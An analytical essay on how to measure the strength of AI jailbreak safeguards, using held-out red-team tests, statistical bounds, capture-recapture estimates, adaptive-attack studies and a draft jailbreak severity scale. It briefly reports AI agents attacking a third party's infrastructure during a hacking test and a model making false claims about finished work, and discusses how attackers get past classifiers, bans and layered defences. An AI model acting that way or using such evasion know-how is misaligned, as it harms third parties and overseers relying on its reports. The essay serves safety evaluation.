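A near-zero score means more after the advice training than after training on near-copies of the test, because the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation. A model trained on near-copies might only have learned to recognise the situation. Anthropic's block rate for its new Fable 5 classifier has the same limitation.

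The usual precaution is to withhold some of the test material from whoever makes the fix. OpenAI did this with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of each test came from an attacker that had not been used to produce Astra's training data. OpenAI ran the prompts on the models without any classifiers.

| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
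|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, gives only the cyber result. The system card adds that the attackers designed these prompts to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to do badly, and the gap between the two models exaggerates how much safer Astra is in ordinary use.

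The published scores combine the familiar and unfamiliar attackers, but they still put bounds on the results for the unfamiliar one. In biology, even if all of Astra's failures came from the unfamiliar attacker, it refused 94.6% of that attacker's prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused at most 11.6% of them, which assumes that all its refusals fell in that half. So Astra's improvement in biology extends well beyond the attacker it trained against.

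The cyber scores don't support the same conclusion. Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacker's prompts, but GPT-5.6 Sol could have refused all of them and still scored 59% overall. That is unlikely, and OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the scores for the two halves separately. OpenAI does report that Astra also improved against attackers that adapt over several messages. Those attackers were quite different from the ones in Astra's training.

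After AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems, OpenAI built a new test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, adding opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident, but OpenAI built the test around that incident and was also strengthening its training in response. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended Astra's card to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

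When OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that test material may have got into the training data, so it wrote a new test using 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Developers could do the same for fixes by having someone else write new attacks after the fix is final.

### Do layers make the next jailbreak matter less?

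Developers have a reasonable reply to the finding that testers keep discovering jailbreaks. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take a lot of effort to find. An attacker also has to get through several layers of safeguards repeatedly to do serious damage. In biology, for example, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help with lab problems, so frequent refusals and bans would get in the way even if a few answers slipped through.

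OpenAI argues that, for cyberattacks, a jailbreak that works on one task is much less of a concern than a universal one. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI says the attacker's effort rises "exponentially" if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

Whether that is right depends on what happens when a step fails. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the attacker would need around 194 attempts on average. If the attacker can retry the failed step, the whole attack takes about 56 requests (50 / 0.9), only six more than with no safeguards. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of steps only if a single failure ends the attempt.

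Account bans could make the second case resemble the first. In this example the attacker would trigger about six blocks before succeeding, so a ban after three blocks would usually stop the attack, unless the attacker could easily open another account. A ban after twenty would rarely stop it.

The argument is also weaker against universal jailbreaks, because one technique can work for every step. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were universal, and some of them worked throughout long tasks. OpenAI agrees that universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind. By September it was also taking narrower failures more seriously. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it still prioritizes broadly reusable attacks but also tracks task-specific failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. It warns that users can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions and accounts.

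Layers of protection can also fail together. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. In the right circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

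Still, there is good evidence that better safeguards make attacks more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking either of the two weaker models at under $300, far below its estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 also stopped the best jailbreak from its automated search, which had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. A criminal with a few hundred dollars will probably choose a weaker model, so the safeguards have some value even if UK AISI could still get past them.

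Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate requests. SecureBio ran the same set of biology requests on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from about 1%.

The reply about layers would be easier to assess if testers retested the whole system under the conditions an attacker would face. UK AISI has tested with bans switched off and with a view of the safeguards' inner workings. This helps it find weaknesses quickly but removes some of the obstacles meant to protect the public. After OpenAI finishes a fix, a second team could start with ordinary accounts, leave the bans on, and record how many accounts it loses before it completes a harmful task. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI appears to have published such a test.

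## How much does it prove when no wider failure is found?

A developer who calls a vulnerability narrow usually relies on a search that found nothing wider, and often reports little more than how long the search lasted. SecurityWeek reported that, for Fable 5, Anthropic pointed to over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing. Those hours are evidence, but how much they rule out depends on how varied the attempts were and whether an attacker would try the same things.

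### The rule of three

Suppose a tester tries n variants of a jailbreak and all of them fail. If each variant had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with that run of failures. The usual convention is to draw the line where the run would happen only 5% of the time:

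(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 variants fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

| Variants tried, all failing | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random jailbreaks was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the upper limit on the share that are universal is 0.3% for each model. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so even if the thousand were a perfectly fair sample, 300,000 or more of those combinations could be universal jailbreaks.

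Timm and colleagues used the same rule to estimate that a universal jailbreak of either model would cost more than $14,000 to find. Their detailed results give that figure for every combination of model and subject where they found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure therefore reflects how much testing they did. Fable 5 could be ten times harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5 is on biology and still get the same figure.

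If the grader misses a share m of successes, the limit also rises, to 3 / (n × (1 − m)). With FAR.AI's overall miss rate of 23.6%, the limit after 300 failures is 1.3% instead of 1%. That is a small correction, but the miss rate might differ on well-defended models. The answers that FAR.AI's staff labelled by hand included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but none of these was a real jailbreak, so the team could not measure the grader's miss rate on those models.

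Near-copies distort the estimate more. Suppose the 300 variants are really ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and the rewordings of an idea always succeed or fail together. The tester has then made only ten independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. When Timm and colleagues count successes, they discount jailbreaks that share many components. Testers who report only failed attempts should make a similar adjustment.

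The rule also works for hours if discoveries arrive at a steady average rate. A thousand hours without a discovery gives an upper limit of three per thousand hours, or one every 333 hours. So the bounty result is compatible with a universal jailbreak that a team of ten could expect to find in about a week.

When Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers on an older Claude model, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, another 3,000 hours of the same work could still have produced as many as three. Anthropic then held a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model in a week, and that one team got through all eight levels with a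 single jailbreak. The public version may have differed from the prototype, and the challenge had eight questions instead of ten. Even if the systems had been identical, the second result wouldn't have contradicted the first.

### Trying again against a 99% block rate

Anthropic's figure for its new Fable 5 classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, comes from a test in which a few attempts presumably did get through. The question then is how quickly an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If 1% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.99^k. That is about half after 69 tries and 95% after 300. (The last figure is the rule of three again, seen from the attacker's side.)

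Real attempts aren't independent, and the error can go either way. Take 100 prompts with an average success rate of 1%. If each works 1% of the time, someone who tries them all once has a 63% chance of a success. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the average is the same, but someone who tries them all is certain to succeed. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, which allows every attempt to have its own probability:

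1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Attackers also learn from their failures. Suppose the first try has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next try's chance by one percentage point. The attacker then reaches a 50% chance of having succeeded after about 11 tries, instead of the 69 it would take if each try's chance stayed at 1%.

Monitoring works in the developer's favour. Suppose that after each failed attempt, the developer notices the attacker with probability d and shuts them out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

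p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds, if p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% |

So a 99% block rate could be nearly useless or quite strong, depending on d. Its strength also depends on whether the developer can really ban an attacker for good. If each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, an attacker who can open ten accounts without the developer linking them has an 84% chance of succeeding on at least one. Developers who publish a block rate should therefore also publish how often blocked attempts lead to a ban and how well they recognise returning users.

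### Estimating how many weaknesses are left

When a search does find some weaknesses, testers can use them to estimate how many remain. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods is capture-recapture. Suppose two teams search the same system separately. The first finds 20 variants, the second finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's variants. If it finds a quarter of everything, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which must be about 60:

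20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams have found 30 different variants between them, out of an estimated total of 60, so about 30 are still unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found one more variant in common, the estimated total would have been 50, and with one fewer it would have been 75.

The method assumes that the teams work independently, that all variants are about equally easy to find, and that the set of variants doesn't change between the two searches. These conditions are hard to meet in jailbreak testing. Testers who read the same forums will find the same easy variants. If ten variants had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 30, with only five left to find, but the overlap might have come from the teams' similar habits. If the developer fixes the first team's finds before the second team starts, the overlap is meaningless.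 A variant that needs a skill neither team has won't affect the estimate, though an attacker might have that skill.

Capture-recapture also gives no answer when both teams find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Testers could avoid this by counting smaller failures. For example, two teams that found no universal jailbreak could compare their lists of jailbreaks that worked on a single question. UK AISI and CAISI have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, so they are in a good position to try this.

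The Good-Turing estimate needs only one team. It relies on the idea that if many of a tester's finds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Suppose a tester has 50 successful attacks and sorts them by the weakness they used. One weakness accounts for 25 of them, another for 15, another for six, and four more weaknesses appear once each. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will use a new weakness is the number seen once divided by the total:

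4 / 50 = 8%

If the tester made 1,000 attempts to get those 50 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new weakness is about 4 in 1,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Its example is a week-long test of a widely used image library, during which the tool recorded the path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was about 0.8 in a million.

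The estimate is useful even though none of the inputs crashed the program. An unseen crash would be on a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the estimate when a long search has found no errors.

To do the same for a language model, testers would have to sort every answer into kinds, including the refusals. This is easy for software because the testing tool can record a program's path automatically. Nobody has an equivalent list of kinds for language models, and the result would depend heavily on how finely the tester divided the answers. If every refusal counts as the same kind, new kinds will be rare and the model will look safe.

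Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, with reasonable but imprecise results. The formula adds f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, it gave 4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70), or about 6,400 paths. After 24 hours, it gave about 5,200. The tool had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was nearly a fifth too high and the second was slightly too low.

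A bigger problem for anyone testing safeguards is that, as Böhme points out, these estimates cover only what the search tool could have produced. They can also be wrong when the search suddenly improves. Ten minutes into one run, the tool had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the tool builds on its own discoveries, as human attackers routinely do, and had just made a useful one.

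### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear once millions of people use a model. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt that usually doesn't trigger a failure may still do so occasionally. They measured how often each prompt triggered one, ranked the prompts by that rate, and studied how the highest rate grows as the number of prompts grows.

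They found a regular pattern at the top of the ranking. If p is the success rate of the best prompt, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. In the invented example below, the tester has measured the first two rows and uses them to predict the rest.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
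| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no successes and reported a clean result. (The real method fits a line to the ten highest rates instead of using two points.)

The team tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That standard is generous, because a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the truth were anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. Still, such forecasts are far better than assuming that a failure nobody has seen will never happen. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Across all their sample sizes,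 the forecasts of the best prompt's success rate were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Measuring a success rate of 0.01% by repetition requires running the prompt tens of thousands of times. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer, using numbers that outside testers often can't get. They also checked the approach on a smaller scale by sampling full answers, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate these small probabilities, which could be used in the same forecasts, but it requires access to the model's internal activity.

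The forecasts also assume that the prompts people send later will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues say that they didn't study attackers who adapt. Their method suits a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will run into a failure, such as GPT-5.5's false claims about finished work. It is less suitable for jailbreaks, where someone looks for prompts that the test left out.

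### Attackers who adapt

In FAR.AI's results, the success rate depended heavily on who chose the attempts. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of those an experienced red-teamer built from the same components. A tester who used only random jailbreaks could have calculated a very precise success rate and still underestimated an expert's by a factor of 12.

The gap can be even wider when attackers study the defence before choosing their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing with a fixed set of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software. Attacks that the team tailored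 to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| A defence that trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

Larger fixed tests wouldn't have helped. Ten times as many attacks from the same collection would have given the inventors a more precise estimate of 2%, but adapted attacks would still have succeeded 96% of the time.

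One defence depends on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Automated attacks got past it 95% of the time with knowledge of the check, and still 76% of the time without it. Human attackers collectively did better than automated search, which succeeded in 69% of cases on a selected set of tasks and defences. In every one of those cases, at least one of the more than 500 entrants in an online contest succeeded.

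These percentages shouldn't be applied to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single defences, several of them small classifiers, and deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They didn't try to measure the resources an attack would need, and their attackers didn't risk losing their accounts. But combining several filters also failed to stop their attacks, which is some reason to doubt that layering defences alone solves the problem.

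The study is much stronger evidence about testing methods. FAR.AI's jailbreaks were fixed prompts, so its result of zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the kind that Nasr and colleagues overturned elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "not a certificate of safety". That caution was justified, because UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round.

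### How much is an hour of expert time worth?

UK AISI often reports how long its experts needed, because the number of attempts means very little when attackers adapt. Davies gave several comparisons in his 2025 talk.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, among recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
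| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

Expert time is a useful measure because it covers attackers who learn as they go and is easy to relate to the effort an attacker would need. The difference between subjects makes sense, because developers had put much more work into their biology safeguards.

Davies himself called time "a pretty rough metric". A short time may depend more on what the testers already had than on the model. The team broke the older model in the last row in ten minutes because they already knew a public attack that worked. Testers also improve with practice, so the six hours UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5 in 2026 may reflect more skill than six hours would have in 2025.

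Search times also depend on luck. If finds arrive at random around some average rate, two equally difficult searches will differ by a factor of 30 or more (ten minutes versus five hours, for example) about 6% of the time. Davies's team has probably seen the pattern often enough to rule out chance, but a system card that reports one search time on each of two models gives readers very little basis for ruling it out.

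Hours of testing by different people don't add up to a meaningful total. A thousand hours might be 25 specialists working for a week or a thousand hobbyists trying for an hour each. Automated testing makes the total even harder to interpret. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, which one person could supervise in a few days.

### What testers should publish

Here are two invented searches that could both lead a developer to announce "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours".

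| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 hobbyists, one hour each | 25 specialists, 40 hours each |
| Record | Unknown | Jailbroke the previous model in six hours |
| Access | Public app, with bans | Programming interface, with classifier verdicts visible and no bans |
| Attempts | 5,000, mostly copies of known prompts | 60,000, based on 400 separate ideas |
| Reason for stopping | The bounty closed | The planned 1,000 hours ran out |

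Search B is much better evidence that the safeguards are hard to break. A customer can learn something about casual misuse from Search A, but most of that search consists of the same few prompts, and bans may have stopped the most persistent people early. A developer could show readers the difference by publishing those five rows, which would take half a page and would not help an attacker.

A search that finds nothing is informative only if the same testers would have found something on a weaker system, so their record matters. FAR.AI's record is strong, because the jailbreaks that failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked hundreds of times on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A bug bounty could include a similar check by having some participants attack an older version known to be vulnerable.

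Why a developer stopped testing matters even when they report no successful attacks. Suppose 1% of attempts get past a system's safeguards, and a developer makes 3,000 attempts. There is about an 80% chance that at least 300 in a row will fail. A developer who keeps testing until that happens can then report that the last 300 attempts all failed, and a reader who applies the rule of three will conclude that the success rate is probably below 1%. The developer may do this in good faith, by making a small fix after every success and restarting the count. If the fixes work, the final run is good evidence, but readers can judge that only if the developer also reports the earlier attempts.

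## How is a narrow failure told apart from a harmless one?

Even a thorough search for variants measures only how far a jailbreak extends. Jailbreaks of any breadth can be grave or harmless, so testers also compare the jailbroken model with what attackers already have. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale that relies heavily on this comparison, so its scores depend on choices testers make before running any tests.

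### Comparing a jailbreak with a baseline

The tester picks a set of harmful tasks and has one group of people attempt them with the jailbroken model. A similar group attempts the same tasks with the baseline, which is the best set of tools they could have used instead. Uplift is how much better the first group does than the second.

Testers need to compare which flaws a jailbroken model and a public tool find, as well as how many. Suppose the model finds 12 of 20 flaws in some code, the tool finds 10, and 7 are on both lists. The totals differ by only 2, but the model found 5 flaws that the tool missed, so an attacker who uses both gets 15 instead of 10.

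They also have to decide which tools count as available. Anthropic mentions scanners, fuzzers, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". It is unclear whether that includes another company's model after someone has jailbroken it. This matters because Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, judged UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 at least as severe as the finding behind the export controls on Fable 5. If each company included the other's jailbroken model in its baseline, both could report that their own flaw gave no uplift. A better rule would count only tools that do the job without a jailbreak, plus downloadable models, since nobody can recall those models and users can strip out their safeguards.

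How often a model succeeds matters too. Suppose a weaker model finds a flaw in 2% of tries and the jailbroken model finds it in 90%. Both can find it, but an attacker who doesn't know where the flaw is would have to check far more wrong answers from the weaker model.

Whether a jailbreak gives any uplift can depend on how long the model's output takes to check. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 flaws, of which five are real, and an expert needs an hour to check each one. That comes to 20 hours per real flaw. If the expert could find one in 15 hours without the model, the jailbreak has made the work slower. If each check takes six minutes, the expert spends only two hours per real flaw, and the uplift is large. The people using the baseline tools need the same amount of expert help, or the comparison will measure the effect of that help instead of the jailbreak's.

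Beginners and experts may also gain very different amounts from a jailbreak. Suppose 100 experts can already carry out some attack, and a jailbreak lets 10,000 beginners do it too. The experts gain nothing, but the number of people who can carry out the attack rises about a hundredfold. A test with only experts would miss this. If the model instead gives a terse hint that only an expert can use, testing only beginners could miss the danger.

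Testers learn the most from new flaws that the baseline tools usually miss, because known or easy flaws tend to produce ties, as those in Amazon's report did.

Some harms don't depend on uplift. When Grok made sexualised images of real people, users could have done most of this with photo-editing software and some patience, but the people in the images were still harmed. A baseline comparison works best when the danger lies in what an attacker does next with the answer.

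### Why the baseline moves

The same jailbreak can give a lot of uplift one year and none the next, because public tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American AI developers, wrote in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice.

A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in danger. Suppose each new model finds 5% more flaws than the one before, and testers compare each jailbroken model only with its predecessor. The uplift is small every time, but after 14 releases attackers can find nearly twice as many flaws. To measure how far attackers' abilities have risen overall, testers could also compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. They would still need the comparison with current tools to see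 what one jailbreak adds.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic developed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Project Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing beyond existing tools, which scores zero and ends the scoring |
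| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | The jailbreak works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which scores zero |

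Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could take weeks of clever prompting yet produce an attack that a beginner could launch.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that techniques testers can find with standard red-team effort fall between the two extremes of discoverability. In its examples, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gives a CJS-0 rating to a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, because tutorials already explain the attack.

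Scorers add the four scores to get a level. Adding makes sense if each extra point means multiplying the danger, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. For example, if each point meant ten times the danger, a technique that scored one point higher on uplift and two points higher on breadth would be 10 × 100 = 1,000 times as dangerous, which corresponds to three extra points in total.

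Zero uplift needs its own rule on such a scale. Multiplying by zero gives zero, but adding a score of zero leaves the points from the other axes in place. That may be why Anthropic has scorers stop when uplift is zero. A zero for breadth needn't stop the scoring, because it represents one vulnerability, which may be enough to do serious harm.

Scorers can raise the computed level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. One is that the jailbreak produced something severe in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Otherwise, a narrow but grave jailbreak could get too low a level. Scorers can also raise the level if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings.

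### Three versions of Log4Shell

Anthropic's Log4Shell example has three hypothetical jailbreaks that each lead a model to find the 2021 logging-software flaw. Two take place in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The third takes place today, when scanners already detect Log4Shell, so it ranks as less severe than the other two and gets CJS-0.

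The December 2021 cases also show why breadth and harm need separate scores. If a technique found Log4Shell and nothing else, its breadth score would be zero, even though a huge number of machines ran the flawed software. A scorer would probably have to raise the computed level to reflect the danger.

CJS-0 seems right for today's output, but it could be wrong for the jailbreak technique. Scanners detect Log4Shell because people have programmed them to look for it. If a jailbroken model found the flaw by examining the code, without having been trained on descriptions of it, the model might also be able to find similar flaws that scanners can't yet detect. Current models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of Log4Shell, so finding it is weak evidence of that ability. But a scorer who gave the technique CJS-0 without testing it further would not learn whether it also worked on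 unknown flaws.

### Scoring the Fable 5 finding twice

The scale makes it easier to see what Anthropic and the US government disagreed about in June. Neither side assigned the ratings below, which are illustrative and based on each side's public description of Amazon's finding.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws | Highest, because users could operate a cyber weapon |
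| Breadth | Not scored, but would be low | High, because users could reach Mythos's cyber abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored, but would be fairly high | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Not scored, but would be high | High |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides had little reason to disagree about the last two axes. Asking a model to fix some code takes no prompting skill, though Amazon's researchers did several steps by hand afterwards. Discoverability is also hard to score. It should get a full score because the request is so ordinary that almost anyone might try it, but a zero because Amazon kept its paper confidential. The full score seems fairer, since Anthropic publicly described the gist of the technique on the day of the order.

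They did disagree about breadth, but capability gain decides the result, because on Anthropic's account there was no uplift, and the scoring ends there without considering breadth. If Anthropic had conceded even a little uplift, the other three axes would have counted too, and the level might have risen by more than one. So on this scale, the difference between no uplift and a little can matter more than the difference between a little and a moderate amount.

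By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak wouldn't score zero for breadth either. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities, and the draft reserves a zero for techniques that work on only one. The company could still call the jailbreak narrow in the everyday sense, but that wouldn't mean it gets the lowest breadth score.

The exploit that Fable 5 wrote shows a tension between the severity scale and Anthropic's blocking policy. The document that introduces the scale also sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Anthropic puts exploit development in the second most dangerous category and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. It makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. But the exploit in Amazon's report would score zero on the severity scale, because every weaker model that Anthropic tested could write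 it too.

Both judgments could be reasonable. A developer may want to block a whole category because it can't check each exploit against every other model, and still give low priority to a leak that turns out to be trivial. But CJS-0 then doesn't mean that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work is also harder to reconcile with its category for exploits, unless a demonstration written to test a patch counts as something different.

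### What an early stop can miss

Capability gain measures how much "a single successful jailbreak" helps an attacker. A scorer who looks only at the reported output may find no uplift and close the report before anyone tries the technique on harder tasks. For example, a researcher might report a prompt that gets a model to explain an attack from a textbook, and the scorer might assign CJS-0 because any search engine would do as well. The same prompt might also have got the model to write an exploit for an unpublished flaw, but nobody tested it on that task.

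Scorers could avoid this by searching for variants first and then rating capability gain on the most dangerous output they find. That would be a lot of work, because developers receive many trivial reports. A quicker option would be to try each technique on 20 harder tasks before rating its capability gain as zero. If all 20 failed, the technique could still work on up to 14% of such tasks, by the same 95% confidence calculation that testers use for variants. That is limited reassurance, but much better than no test.

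It is also unclear whether scorers can raise a CJS-0 rating. Anthropic lets them raise the computed level when the rubric underestimates the real risk, but has them stop before computing a total if a finding provides zero uplift. The risk of underestimating seems greatest for these findings, so Anthropic should state in the next draft that the stop is provisional.

The other large gap is in how the draft handles disputes. It doesn't name anyone to decide what goes in the baseline, use the discretion to raise a level, or hear an appeal. There is also a conflict of interest, because developers whose models it would rate are helping to write it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that labs contest the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI reports to them and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. If Amazon scored a finding CJS-3 and Anthropic scored it CJS-0, they could use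 the draft to locate their disagreement but not to determine whose score stood.

The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from computing a high level and then explaining it away. But a developer who wanted a low level could still choose a generous baseline, score capability gain as zero and follow every rule in the draft.

### What CVSS suggests about the scale

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate flaws in software. A rater answers a fixed list of questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers can reach it over a network and whether they need a password. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

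The designers of CVSS intended the score not to depend on who does the rating. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), however, reports that 85% of the evaluators in its sample found CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful. The researchers used earlier work and a discussion with three experienced evaluators to identify problems in the documentation and common types of flaw that raters might score differently. The 85% figure measures evaluators' opinions, not the share of flaws on which two raters disagree.

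Raters will probably disagree more over jailbreaks. In the same study, a CVSS assessment took about five minutes on average, because raters can answer most of the questions from a description of the flaw. Measuring uplift takes longer unless the answer is obvious, because someone has to choose a baseline, run several models and judge the results. Small disagreements also add up. If two raters agree on each of four axes 80% of the time, and agreement on one axis is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

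The two systems also differ in how scores change over time. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10 because the base score describes the flaw and doesn't fall when scanners can detect it. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell drops to CJS-0 because the scale measures the extra help an attacker gets, and scanners can already find that flaw. Records of CJS levels need to include the date and baseline for each one, or old levels will be impossible to interpret.

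Even accurate severity scores can mislead people about what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS scores ignore whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected machine. It cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances.

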